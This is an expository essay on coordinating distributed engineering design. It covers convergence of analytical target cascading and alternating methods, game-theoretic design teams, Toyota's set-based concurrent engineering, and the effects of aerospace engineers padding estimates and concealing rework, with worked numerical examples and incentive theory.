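### Twenty redesigns where there had been a thousand

Tosserams and colleagues compared the penalty method, the method of multipliers and the alternating method on four test problems. In the smallest, two agents divide seven variables and share one of them. Each agent had to redesign its part about 1,000 times to reach an accurate answer with the penalty method, compared with about 20 times with the alternating method.

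The alternating method cut computation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on a problem with 14 variables and five agents on three levels, with the largest reductions at the highest accuracy. On a structure of three beams and two rods, it cut computation by a factor of 10 to 100.

The remaining test repeated the 14-variable problem with targets that a design could meet exactly. This makes the correct prices all zero, so the penalty method has no disadvantage. It did about as well as the method of multipliers. The alternating method still needed 10 to 20 times less computation than either, even though it began by moving the prices away from zero. Part of its advantage therefore comes from not making the agents settle before every update.

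These comparisons are all between versions of target cascading. Tosserams and colleagues didn't compare it with a single optimizer, which they expected would usually need less computation if a company could use one.

### What the proofs cover

The main condition in the proofs is convexity. A convex cost is bowl-shaped, and in a convex set of allowed designs, any blend of two allowed designs is also allowed. When both are convex, a design that no small change can improve is the best overall.

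In their proof, Michelena and colleagues split the tree into an upper and a lower block and optimize them in turn. Each turn lowers the total penalized objective or leaves it unchanged, and the total can't fall forever, so it approaches some value. In the limit, each block is the best possible given the other. That alone doesn't guarantee the best overall design when a constraint ties the two blocks' variables together, as a stress limit did for the two agents in Martins and Ning's simulated wing. In target cascading, each agent works with its own copies of the shared variables, so no constraint involves both blocks, and Michelena and colleagues could show that the two separate optima make up an optimum for the whole.

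The proof also requires two neighboring blocks to settle before the process extends to the next level. It doesn't cover simply going down the tree and back up, although Michelena and colleagues found that this converged in most of their applications. The result applies to the penalized problem, so in the wing example with a weight of 1, it would guarantee copies of 6 and 8.

The methods with multipliers have a stronger guarantee that they will converge to the solution of the original problem with no gap. The guarantee requires convexity for both methods. The method of multipliers also requires weights that never decrease, while the alternating method requires fixed weights and agents that take turns. All four of Tosserams and colleagues' test problems contain nonlinear equations that break the convexity condition, so their results are some evidence that the methods also work when the problem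 isn't convex.

### Discrete choices and badly chosen weights

Many vehicle models are far from convex. Papalambros plots a car's simulated fuel economy against its final drive ratio, and the curve is noisy, with sudden jumps. He writes that no standard methods exist for problems that mix continuous and discrete choices, and that even the best algorithms are "only heuristic solvers for most problems of practical value."

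A discrete choice can lead the agents to a poor agreement. Suppose the only available spars make the wing 6 or 9 units thick. A thickness of 6 is better, with a total cost of 20 rather than 26. Starting as before from a copy of 10 and a price of 0, the alternating method reaches 6 if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, the structures agent picks 9 in the first round because 9 is closer to the copy of 10, and it stays at 9 in every later round. The aerodynamics agent also settles on 9, so the copies match exactly.

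A large weight is harmful in that case, but with little or no penalty, an agent whose cost keeps falling as the wing gets thicker may ask for infinite thickness whenever the price is too low. When costs are non-convex, the penalty must also be strong enough to make the combined objective bowl-shaped near the solution. Tosserams and colleagues note that larger weights slow the alternating method, so an engineer with a non-convex problem has reasons both to raise the weight and to lower it.

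Leaving the gap unsquared removes the flat spot but makes the weight harder to choose. Han and Papalambros (2010), in *A Note on the Convergence of Analytical Target Cascading With Infinite Norms*, proved that suitable weights exist when the penalty depends on the largest mismatch. In the wing example, that penalty is w|t₁ − t₂|, and agents that take turns, starting from a copy of 10, reach 7 only if w is exactly 6, the correct price. At w = 8, they agree on 8 and stop.

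*Global Complexity Bound of a Proximal ADMM for Linearly-Constrained Nonseparable Nonconvex Composite* (Kong and Monteiro, 2023) analyzes a modified alternating method for some non-convex problems. The method changes the prices more cautiously, discourages large moves and tests when to raise the weight. The result holds only under extra conditions on both the problem and these settings. Guarantees for non-convex problems also tend to be weaker, usually ensuring only a design that no small change would improve.

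### An agent that misstates its cost

Houska, Frasch and Diehl (2016), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Based Algorithm for Distributed Nonconvex Optimization*, describe a related method as negotiating shared prices. Each agent in these algorithms takes the current price as given and returns the design that minimizes its real cost, whereas a human negotiator might hold out for a better deal. Michelena and colleagues assume that the models describe the product adequately. If an agent optimizes something other than its real cost, the proofs still apply, but to the wrong problem.

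Suppose the aerodynamics agent is honest that its ideal thickness is 10 but exaggerates how bad a smaller thickness would be. If it acts as though it were minimizing k(t − 10)², the agents will agree on a thickness of (4 + 10k)/(1 + k).

| What the aerodynamics agent does | Agreed thickness | Price | Its true cost | Structures agent's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth (k = 1) | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
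| Triples its cost (k = 3) | 8.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 22.5 |
| Multiplies its cost by 9 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 0.36 | 29.16 | 29.52 |
| Repeats 10 every round | 10 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

In every row the process converges and the copies match. An agent that exaggerates its cost threefold gives exactly the same answers as one whose cost really is three times as high, so the coordinator can't detect the exaggeration from the copies or the prices and would need to examine the aerodynamic model.

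In the last row, the agent refuses to move, and the price rises until the structures agent gives in. This requires no false model. An invented limit is nearly as effective and may be easier to defend, much like the padded estimates some aerospace engineers give. If the aerodynamics agent claims that the wing must be at least 9 units thick, the agreed value is 9, and the true costs are 1 and 25.

If both agents triple their costs, the thickness returns to 7 but the price rises to 18. The design is right again, but a manager who used the price to judge the value of a thinner wing would overestimate it by a factor of three.

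Removing the coordinator doesn't solve the problem. *Distributed Multi-objective Multidisciplinary Design Optimization algorithms* (Noori, 2012) proposes that agents average their values with their neighbors' values, take a step toward their own objectives, and then move to the nearest value their constraints allow. In the usual form, the steps shrink over time. An agent that kept sending 10 would pull an honest partner all the way to 10, because the partner's steps back toward 4 would become too small to offset the averaging.

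Exaggeration helps an agent in these examples because no agent actually pays the price. Suppose the aerodynamics agent had to pay the structures agent for thickness, in the same units as its design cost. If it stated its cost truthfully, its bill would be 51, made up of a design cost of 9 and a payment of 42 for 7 units of thickness at a price of 6. Tripling its stated cost would raise the bill to 78.75. But it could now gain by understating its cost. If it stated an eighth of the true figure, the price would fall to 1.33 and the wing would be 4.67 units thick. The agent's bill would drop to about 34.7, even though the total design cost would rise from 18 to 28.9.

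## Design teams that react to each other in turn, and Toyota's alternative

Target cascading needs someone to set up the penalties and update their weights. Most design teams work more simply. Each group optimizes its own part using the other groups' latest values, sends out its new values, and starts again when the other groups' values change.

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the groups react to one another. If each change causes a larger change elsewhere, the design drifts or cycles, and this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. Toyota's engineers exchange ranges of workable designs instead of single values. There are good reasons to expect that exchanging ranges prevents cycling, but the evidence that it explains Toyota's speed is weak.

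### Design as a game

According to *A Study of Student Design Team Behaviors in Complex System Design*, by Austin-Breneman, Honda and Yang, Vincent proposed in 1983 that engineers could use game theory to study this arrangement, and Lewis and Mistree developed the idea in the 1990s. The groups are the players, and in the basic version each group knows only its own objective, has sole control of certain variables, and tells the others the current values of those variables.

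The process can settle only at a *Nash equilibrium*, a design at which no group can improve its own result by changing only its own variables. Such a design can still be poor for every group.

Suppose that two electronics boxes on a satellite share a radiator. One group chooses the power x that its box draws, and another group chooses the power y for the other box. Each would like 10 units, but heat from both boxes reduces performance. Their costs are

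(x − 10)² + 0.5xy and (y − 10)² + 0.5xy.

For any given y, the first group does best with x = 10 − 0.25y, and the second group follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. Both rules hold at the equilibrium, x = y = 8, where each group has a cost of 36. If the first group alone reduced its power to 7, its cost would rise to 37, so it has no reason to do so. But if both groups reduced their power to 7, each would have a cost of 33.5, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

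This happens because each group has adjusted its own variable until small changes barely affect its own cost. A small concession therefore adds little to that group's cost but can reduce the other group's by much more. Here, going from 8 to 7 raises the first group's cost by 1 and lowers the second group's by 4, but the first group's objective doesn't include that reduction.

### When the rounds settle

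The radiator groups would at least reach their equilibrium quickly, because neither reacts much to the other. If y is wrong by 1 unit, the best reply x is wrong by only a quarter of a unit.

In general, suppose the first group's best value moves by a when the second group's value moves by 1, and the second group's best value moves by b when the first group's value moves by 1. If the second group's value starts at a distance e from the equilibrium, the first group's reply is off by ae, and the second group's next value is off by abe. Each round therefore multiplies the error by ab. The process settles if ab is between −1 and 1, and moves away from the equilibrium if ab is outside that range.

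The table shows the error in the second group's value, starting from 10 units.

| Rounds completed | Slopes 0.8 and 0.9 | Slopes 1.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 201 |

An equilibrium exists in both cases. With slopes of 1.5 and 0.9, groups that started exactly at the equilibrium would stay there, but any error would grow. The error can still shrink when one group reacts strongly, since slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 multiply it by 0.75.

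If one slope is positive and the other negative, the groups overshoot the equilibrium, and the value lands on alternate sides of it. With slopes of 1 and −1, the error goes from 10 to −10 and back forever. *A study of convergence in decentralized design* (Chanron and Lewis, 2003) used the cobweb model from economics, which describes markets where farmers decide what to plant based on last year's prices. A high price leads to a glut, which leads to a low price and then a shortage.

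Real responses are usually curved, so the slopes at the equilibrium determine only what happens near it. Chanron, Singh and Lewis, in *Equilibrium stability in decentralized design systems*, used nonlinear control theory to study such cases, with a pressure vessel as the example. *Enhanced Convergence in Distributed Design Processes* adds a way to estimate the domain of attraction, the region of starting designs from which the groups are certain to settle. Whether the groups converge may therefore depend on their first draft.

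### More than two groups

Chanron and Lewis (2004), in *Convergence and stability in distributed design of large systems*, turned to linear system theory for larger problems. The response slopes go into a matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the slope of group i's response to group j. If all the groups move at once, the errors after each round are

new errors = A × old errors.

The process settles from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which A scales a particular pattern of errors. For two groups, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of ab, so the condition is the same as before. With slopes of 0.8 and 0.9, each round multiplies the error by about 0.85, and two rounds of simultaneous moves reduce the error as much as one round of taking turns.

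Groups that would converge in pairs may diverge when they all react to each other. Suppose each of three groups moves its value by 0.6 for every unit that either of the others moves. Any two of them would converge quickly, because two successive reactions shrink an error to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its size. With all three, an error of 10 in every value becomes 12, then 14.4, because each group reacts to both of the others. This growth factor of 1.2 per round is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their responses.

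The order in which the groups solve their problems can also affect whether their errors shrink. Devendorf, Cormier and Lewis (2010) call this order the process architecture in *Development of a Distributed Design Toolkit for Analyzing Process Architectures*. If the three groups react in the opposite direction, with slopes of −0.6, and all move at once, the errors go from 10 to −12 to 14.4 and keep growing. If they take turns, with each using the newest values, every error is below 1 after four rounds. With slopes of +0.6, the groups diverge whether they move at once or take turns.

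### A satellite designed by computer and by students

*A Comparison of Information Passing Strategies in System Level Modeling* (2017) compared a plain game of this kind with two alternatives on the design of a satellite. From the given starting design, the plain game fell into a limit cycle, repeating the same loop of designs without settling on one. Multidisciplinary design optimization with a central facilitator and a modified game without one both converged. The modified game ended in a smaller region of the Pareto set, so its outcome is more predictable but fewer trade-offs can be reached.

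The study also merged three groups into two, to see whether the facilitator would do better if the groups shared more information. The average number of rounds didn't change significantly, as long as the information passed between the groups was close to linear, but the number of rounds varied less from run to run.

In Austin-Breneman and colleagues' description of the modified game, the groups work at the same time, using expected values for each other's results, subject to a consistency constraint. They can also exchange gradients, which show how much each variable affects each result. In the radiator example, the first group would learn that each extra unit of its power raises the second group's cost by 4. If both groups added this effect to their own costs and kept it up to date, they would settle at about 6.7 units each, which is Pareto optimal. They would also react to each other twice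 as strongly, with slopes of −0.5 instead of −0.25, so exchanging gradients makes convergence a little slower in this example.

Austin-Breneman and colleagues tested whether people designing a satellite would use any gradient they received, as a computer does. The test had four teams of three graduate students, who had three years of work experience on average. Most of the teams had a member who had taken a course in multidisciplinary optimization. One student in each team was responsible for the payload and orbit, one for power and one for propulsion. Teammates sat in separate rooms, communicated by instant message, and had an hour to reduce both the satellite's mass and the size of the smallest ground detail it could resolve. A spreadsheet calculated the gradients for them. Expected and calculated values in the final design could differ by up to 10 percent.

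No team found a feasible design much closer to the Pareto set than the one it started with, and no team improved both objectives in the same round. The messages seldom mentioned the gradients. The students preferred trial and error, such as doubling or halving a value to see what happened, or they adjusted one variable at a time as if the others didn't depend on it.

Three of the four teams submitted designs that broke the 10 percent limit on mismatch. One design appeared to be Pareto optimal but had a mismatch of 25 percent. Another had a mismatch of more than 100 percent, which the team never discussed. The third team chose a design with a reported mismatch of 10,305 percent, even though its second design was within the limit and among the best any team produced. By the study's formula, a mismatch can't exceed 200 percent unless one of the values is negative, so the chosen design probably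 made no physical sense.

The only team to submit a feasible design worked in sequence, with each student using the previous one's actual results. This was slow but kept the mismatch small. Four teams of students using unfamiliar software can't show how professionals behave, but their results do show that a correction has no effect if the agents ignore it, and that people can lose track of consistency even when they know the limit.

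### Why large projects oscillate

*Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier, 2003) modelled a project as a set of components, each of which had its own decisions and affected the others' performance. When the components were interdependent, even simple ones produced a "rugged landscape", meaning that the project had many designs that no small change could improve, although better designs existed. Under some conditions the project's performance oscillated, and under others the project drifted toward poor designs.

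Larger projects were more likely to oscillate, and oscillated more severely. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (2011) summarizes the result by saying that failure rates grow exponentially with the number of components or dependencies.

A standard result from random matrix theory, which Mihm and colleagues used, illustrates why size matters. If every component responds to every other with a random slope, as often negative as positive and typically about 0.2 in size, the largest eigenvalue is roughly 0.2 times the square root of the number of components. It reaches the limit of 1 at about 25 components. At 100 components it is about 2, so the errors roughly double in every round, even though no single link is strong.

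In the same calculation, if each of the 100 components depends on only nine others, the largest eigenvalue falls to about 0.6 and the project settles. Mihm and colleagues recommend making a design modular in this way. They also recommend that groups communicate changes immediately and share preliminary results.

*Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* also describes later work on hierarchies by Mihm and colleagues. They found that projects solved problems faster when one function took the lead and anchored the solution. They also found that how a company arranged its middle management made little difference. They advised leaving local choices to the lowest level and keeping front-line groups small.

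### Design churn

Delays can make progress uneven even when the project is converging. Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues (2003), in *Information hiding in product development*, define design churn as a pattern in which the number of unsolved problems doesn't fall steadily. A manager at a car company described the experience: "We just churn and chase our tails." By information hiding they mean the ordinary delay between finishing work and releasing it. (Deliberate concealment, which some aerospace engineers practice, is a separate problem.)

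Their model divides the project between local teams, which design components, and a system team, which integrates them. It keeps three lists of open problems: L for the local teams, S for the system team, and H for results that the system team has finished but not yet released. In each time step, a team completes a fraction of its work and creates some rework for other tasks. A matrix W_L holds the fractions of local work that remain or reappear. Between releases, the local teams' work follows

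new L = W_L × L.

Meanwhile, H accumulates until the system team releases its results, which it does every T steps. The local teams then receive all of H at once, along with rework from the system team's current tasks. The number of open problems falls between releases and jumps at each one.

Yassine and colleagues test whether the project eventually finishes by multiplying the matrices for all the steps in one release cycle. If every eigenvalue of the product is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the work shrinks to zero. The jumps can still occur in a project that passes this test, so a manager can't tell from one bad month whether the project is in trouble.

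They applied the model to a car's interior, using data from an earlier study of an automaker. Stylists were responsible for the interior's appearance, and engineers for making sure the company could build it. The engineers told the stylists about infeasible features at a weekly meeting, but the stylists sent new scans of their clay models only about every six weeks. So the engineers might spend five weeks on a door panel that the stylists had already changed.

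The largest eigenvalue was 0.9943 per week, so the slowest-shrinking part of the work would fall by only about a quarter in the 52 weeks allotted to the design. The model therefore predicted that the project would finish late even if nobody changed the requirements. Six-week releases led to about 10 percent more total work than weekly ones.

The instrument panel, door trim and center console caused most of the delay. Adding staff to the center console would speed up the whole project, but adding them to the overhead system would make almost no difference. In the model, sending more frequent updates about those three components also worked better than doing so for all ten. Each update removes errors but also creates rework, and Yassine and colleagues warn that too much feedback at once can make a project unstable.

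The model's numbers are rough. Engineers and stylists rated each dependency as strong, medium, weak or absent in a survey, and the researchers converted the ratings to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The model leaves out changes in requirements during the project, which the participants considered a critical source of their difficulties, and it can't reproduce the program's history. But engineers independently ranked the same three components as the most complex, and they had seen the jumps after each release of styling data. The model is more convincing as an explanation of the jumps than as a forecast of the finishing date.

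### Toyota's ranges

More frequent communication shortens the delay, but the groups still send each other single values that they may soon replace. Allen Ward ran into this problem when he wrote a program to design mechanical systems automatically. According to *Reducing Rework by Applying Set-Based Practices Early in the Systems Engineering Process* (Kennedy, Sobek and Kennedy, 2013), he couldn't guarantee that the usual cycle of proposing and testing a design would converge, and when it didn't, the program looped forever. Ward rewrote the program to work with sets of possible designs. The new version either was certain to converge or quickly established that no solution existed.

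Ward then looked for companies that designed products in a similar way and found Toyota. In *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995), Ward, Liker and colleagues named the practice set-based concurrent engineering. Most carmakers at the time tried to fix specifications early and build few prototypes. Toyota's engineers delayed decisions, gave suppliers firm specifications very late, and had them build many prototypes, yet Toyota developed cars unusually fast.

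*Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (Sobek, Ward and Liker, 1999) describes three principles. Each group maps the designs that would work from its own point of view. The groups then look for the overlap between their sets. Finally, they establish that a design is feasible before committing to it.

The two agents that preferred wing thicknesses of 4 and 10 could work this way. Suppose the structures agent could accept anything from 4 to 8, and the aerodynamics agent anything from 6 to 12. They would immediately discard everything outside 6 to 8. After more tests, the structures agent might rule out values above 7.5 and the aerodynamics agent values below 6.5, and they would keep narrowing the range until one value remained.

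This process can't cycle, because the range only gets smaller. Once the agents have discarded 4 and 10, neither can bring them back. Strong reactions caused problems in the earlier examples because each agent replaced its whole answer in every round. Each agent also promises that every value left in its range will work, so it doesn't have to start again when the other agent chooses a value within that range. If the ranges don't overlap, the agents learn this at the start.

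The guarantee holds only if the promises are correct. An agent that later finds its range too optimistic has to reopen the decision. Separate ranges can also mislead when the variables interact. A long wing and a thin spar may each work with other choices but not with each other, so the groups have to share their trade-offs as well as their limits. Sobek and colleagues concede that finding the overlap may itself take several rounds.

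An overlap doesn't identify the best design either, so someone still has to choose among the remaining values. As in target cascading, an agent could influence that choice by inventing a limit.

### The cost, and the evidence from Toyota

A company that uses this method pays for designs it will never sell. Ward and colleagues write that Toyota's suppliers sometimes multiplied prototypes "to an apparently absurd degree." Suppliers also face uncertainty for longer. Engineers at Delphi, an American parts maker, reported considerable difficulty working from Toyota's broad guidelines and late prices.

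The expense may be worthwhile if it prevents costlier changes later. Some large companies told Kennedy and colleagues that they spent 70 to 80 percent of their development effort redoing earlier work, though these figures were unconfirmed. Ford and Sobek (2003), in *Modeling Real Options to Switch Among Alternatives in Product Development*, treat each extra design as an option, a payment that keeps a choice open until the company knows more. Simulations based on this idea show that a project can lose value by narrowing its choices too slowly or too quickly.

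The evidence that Toyota worked this way is fairly good. Ward and colleagues interviewed several of its senior managers and about 15 of its line engineers, and questioned 15 suppliers to Toyota and other carmakers. Their evidence on the other carmakers is thinner, because they conducted only slightly more interviews at all of those companies combined than at Toyota, and mostly with less senior people. Toyota's engineers also disagreed about one important practice, ordering castings before fixing certain dimensions. Some said they did this only when a program was running late.

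Ward had the theory before the visits, so he risked seeing what he hoped to see. But the researchers didn't find it everywhere. In an account for the Lean Enterprise Institute, Liker recalls that engineers at Mazda and Nissan couldn't make sense of the idea, while a Toyota manager drew Ward's process on the board without being prompted.

It is much harder to show that the method made Toyota fast. Toyota differed from its competitors in many other ways, and no company ran the same project with and without set-based design. A consortium of American companies that began a study in 1997 also found that Toyota's practices and results were unlike everyone else's, but that study still compares other companies with a single unusual one. The later paper by Kennedy and colleagues isn't independent evidence, since Sobek had worked on the original research and his two coauthors belonged to a firm that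 works with companies on product development.

Even the comparison of speeds is uncertain, because companies start measuring development time at different points, usually when management approves a design. Toyota's engineers said that Chrysler had spent twice as long as Toyota working on the bodies of two car lines before that point.

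## Aerospace engineers who pad their estimates and conceal rework

Design groups can cycle or drift even when everyone reports values honestly. But engineers sometimes give each other numbers they know are wrong. They overstate the mass, power or money their part needs so they have something to give up later, and they hide work that will have to be redone. Their colleagues expect this and adjust for it, which gives everyone more reason to do it.

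The interviews that document engineers padding estimates and concealing rework come from only a few organizations. In simulations, padding usually makes designs worse and concealment delays projects. Economic theory helps explain why sensible people do both and suggests some remedies, but the remedies require information or trust that a company may not have.

### Something in the back pocket

For *Biased Information Passing Between Subsystems Over Time in Complex System Design* (2015), Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang interviewed ten subsystem designers and two system integrators at a large aerospace organization. Two of the engineers estimated that designers settle 80 to 90 percent of disputes informally with their counterparts in other groups. Only about 2 to 5 percent reach a panel of senior managers, so in most negotiations nobody responsible for the whole system sees the numbers.

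Most of the designers independently used the phrase "keeping something in my back pocket." One group had padded its budget estimate by 30 percent with tests and tasks it could easily drop, because it expected managers to cut the budget later. One engineer described reporting a mass with a 30 percent cushion at the start of a project and reducing the cushion to 10 percent near the final design review.

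The engineers called these cushions "margins," a word that ordinarily means an allowance for uncertainty. If a designer's best estimate for a part is 100 kg, and similar parts have ended up as much as 10 kg heavier, 110 kg is an honest figure to plan with. A strategic margin is a further amount the designer adds for bargaining. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the designer reports them as a single number and both tend to shrink as the project goes on. But an honest margin shrinks when tests reduce the uncertainty, while the designer gives up a strategic one when somebody asks for a concession.

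*Networked Miscommunication* (Meluso, 2020) found that some engineers at a Fortune 500 company used "estimate" to mean the current design's value, while others meant the value they expected the finished design to have. Two honest engineers could therefore report different masses for the same part, so a surprising number isn't proof of padding. The company combined both kinds of figure into single totals without realizing it.

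### Ten percent at every level

Suppose a part should weigh 100 kg and its estimate passes up through five levels of an organization, each of which adds 10 percent. The estimate grows to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161 kg, a total margin of 61 percent. This can happen without any bargaining if each level allows for the same uncertainty, unaware that the levels below have already done so.

If each level passed on the estimate and the margin separately, the manager at the top would see 100 kg and could choose one suitable allowance. With a single number, the manager has to guess how much of it is margin. Dividing by 1.61 gives the right answer here, but it would cut an unpadded estimate of 100 kg to 62 kg. An engineer who expects that cut has to pad the estimate to get the 100 kg the part needs.

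Systems engineers, who set requirements for the subsystems and combine the results, do make this kind of adjustment. In a 2018 study with Austin-Breneman that forms part of the dissertation, Meluso interviewed seven aerospace practitioners with an average of 30 years' experience. They said that a subsystem group with an easy requirement meets it and keeps quiet about the slack. Several described countering this by asking for "a little more than you think everybody realistically can do" and letting the groups push back. The requirement is then also a bargaining position, and a group can't tell how much of it the mission needs.

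### What padding does to a design

Austin-Breneman and colleagues simulated padding with two groups that take turns optimizing their own parts. They compared three kinds of reporting on 15 standard test problems, using 100 random starting points for each problem.

| Bias | Reported values | Final design | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True values | Baseline | Baseline |
| Constant | 1.3 times the true values | Usually further from Pareto optimal | Usually about the same |
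| Shrinking | 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 times the true values, then true values | About as good as with no bias | Usually more |

The damage could depend heavily on which group padded its values. On one problem, the honest groups ended 19 percent away from the Pareto set, where 100 percent is the distance between the set's extreme points. The distance rose to 773 percent when only the first group padded its values by a constant 30 percent, but stayed at 19 percent when only the second group did. A company that knew which group's padding did the most damage might therefore gain a lot by getting that group to report honestly.

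The result for shrinking bias is less reassuring than it looks, because the groups are free to revise everything, unlike engineers on real projects. The bias is gone by the fourth round, and the groups continue honestly from wherever it left them. The interviewees said engineers had made irreversible decisions early, based on padded figures. Some blamed such figures for one project's switch to a substantially different architecture, which led to major cost overruns.

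Padding can also improve a design by accident. In the earlier example of two electronics boxes sharing a satellite's radiator, each group wanted 10 units of power, and they settled at 8 units and a cost of 36 each. If both overstate their power by 30 percent, each group cuts its own power to allow for the other's overstated heat, and they settle at about 7.5 units and a cost of 34.5 each. Both costs fall because the exaggeration partly makes up for the harm to the other group that each had been ignoring. If only the first group exaggerates, its cost falls to 33.4 and the other group's rises to 37, so each group does better by padding whether or not the other does.

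Meluso and Austin-Breneman's simulation shows how estimates can become padded without anyone reporting a false number. Seven subsystem groups estimate the masses of their parts of a textbook satellite by averaging samples from records of similar parts. A group that favors high masses stops sampling once its average is slightly above the historical value, but continues if the average is below that value or too far above it. With unbiased groups, the satellite's estimated mass ended an average of 14 kg above the roughly 1,500 kg expected from past satellites. When the subsystem groups favored high masses and the systems engineer favored low ones, it ended 104 kg above.

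Unbiased groups needed about 4.5 times as many samples as biased ones. The extra sampling raised a subsystem group's score for its own estimate by only 6 percent on average, so the groups had little reason to do it, even though it raised the score for the whole satellite's estimate by 156 percent.

Changing the systems engineer's bias made little difference, which suggests that demanding requirements don't offset padding. But the simulated systems engineer could only make the groups more reluctant to stop sampling. A real one can refuse to give a group more mass, so the simulation is weak evidence about tough requirements in general.

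### The liars' club

Engineers who overstate what their part needs may also understate how much work remains on it. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) is named after the nickname for weekly meetings of team leaders at a major defense contractor. Each leader concealed that their own subsystem was behind schedule, hoping that someone else would have to admit a delay first. The schedule would then slip for everybody, and the others could finish their rework without being blamed.

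Groups have other reasons to conceal problems. A group that approves faulty work appears to be on schedule, and the groups waiting for that work stop complaining. Honesty can be severely punished. A manager at a carmaker said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch." A group that hides faults can also spread the repairs over a longer period. An engineer at an electronics company told the researchers that design engineers there regularly delayed reporting problems to avoid the paperwork for a design change.

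Ford and Sterman compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so. A leader who exposes another group's problems gains time and shifts the blame, but invites retaliation. Staying silent is the cooperative choice, and people who expect to work together for years have good reason to keep doing it. People who give advice about prisoner's dilemmas usually try to encourage cooperation, but the company would like this cooperation to break down, so the silence is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

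To estimate the effect of concealing rework, Ford and Sterman modelled a chip development project they call Python, which was scheduled for 39 weeks but took 69. When a group in the model conceals a fault, it approves the work and passes it on. Other groups then build on that work, so they have more to redo when testing reveals the fault.

| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | Week 62 | Week 77 |
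| Work done, as a share of the original scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the product, as a share of the original scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

With full concealment, progress looked better for most of the original schedule. Later, the reported share of completed work fell for ten weeks as testing uncovered the faults. The model's testers found and reported every fault they could, but they couldn't detect some mistakes in the product's definition, because a chip can match its specification and still not be what the customer needs.

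Concealment explains only part of the delay, since the simulated project finished 23 weeks late even when everyone was honest. Concealment also reduced the time saved by doing more of the work in parallel. Increasing the overlap between phases by 50 percent saved almost 30 weeks with no concealment but only 11 weeks with full concealment, because more work had already been built on the hidden faults.

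The real project probably fell between these extremes. Ford and Sterman estimated that its groups concealed half of the rework they found, and say their fieldwork suggests the fraction is often higher. They made that estimate while fitting the model to the project, so the fit doesn't independently confirm it.

### Why sensible people do it

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that combine tasks an employer can measure with tasks it can't. Its main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics expected to raise scores at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. An engineer's job also combines the two kinds of task, since a company can easily measure a part's mass and delivery date but not whether the engineer warned another group about a problem in time.

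Suppose an engineer is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Suppose also that the value to the project is the hours spent on the engineer's own part multiplied by the hours spent warning other groups about problems. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the company now pays a bonus for progress on the part, every hour spent on warnings costs the engineer money. The engineer might then work 50 hours but spend them all on the part, which would make the value 50 × 0 = 0.

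The best bonus in this example is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved the same result for a more general model in which the unmeasured task is essential, the two tasks compete for attention, and people are willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. They warn that it is dangerous to reward people for individual projects when their contributions to the team are hard to measure.

Abolishing bonuses may not be enough, because promotion is an incentive too. Ford and Sterman argue that managers who successfully conceal problems are likely to be promoted, which teaches everyone else to do the same.

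Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that a company should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An aerospace company might apply this by paying designers for performance while independent estimators on fixed salaries report masses and problems. But the designer may be the only person who knows about a problem, and the estimator would then depend on the designer's account.

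Rewarding everyone for the success of the whole project creates a different problem, which Holmstrom (1982) analyzed in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. The theory concerns teams in which people can observe the total output but not each other's effort, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose five groups work on a project, each unit of effort adds 1 to its value, and an effort of a costs the group a²/2. The total gain after costs is greatest, at 2.5, when every group supplies an effort of 1. If the groups share the value equally, each receives only a fifth of what its effort adds, so it supplies an effort of only 0.2, and the total gain falls to 0.9.

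Holmstrom's solution requires someone outside the team who can keep the money when the team falls short. In the example, each group could receive 1 if the total output reaches 5, and nothing otherwise. A group that expects the others to do their full share loses everything by doing less. But if it expects the others to do nothing, it will do nothing too. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such contracts don't generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. The payment must also depend on something the company can verify, such as the weight of the finished aircraft. Paying for reported progress would give all the groups another reason to stay silent.

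### Paying for truthful reports

*Changing Subsystem Information Strategies Using Weighted Objectives* (Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang, 2015), a second paper by the same team, proposes weighted objectives that reward subsystem groups for improving the whole system. In simulations on test problems, the team found that this may reduce the error caused by biased information.

The wing example shows how such a weighting could work. The aerodynamics agent exaggerates because its score is best at a thickness of 10, not at the compromise of 7. If its score also counts the structures agent's cost, and so becomes

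(t − 10)² + w(t − 4)²,

a weight of 0.5 moves its preferred thickness to 8, and a weight of 1 moves it to 7, where it has no reason to exaggerate. For this to work, the company has to express both costs in the same units, choose the weight, and know the structures agent's true cost. If it has to ask the structures agent for that cost, the agent can exaggerate it.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found payments that make truthful reporting the best strategy even when the head of the company has no independent information. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, describe the usual version, in which a manager's pay depends on their own division's actual profit and all the other divisions' reported profits.

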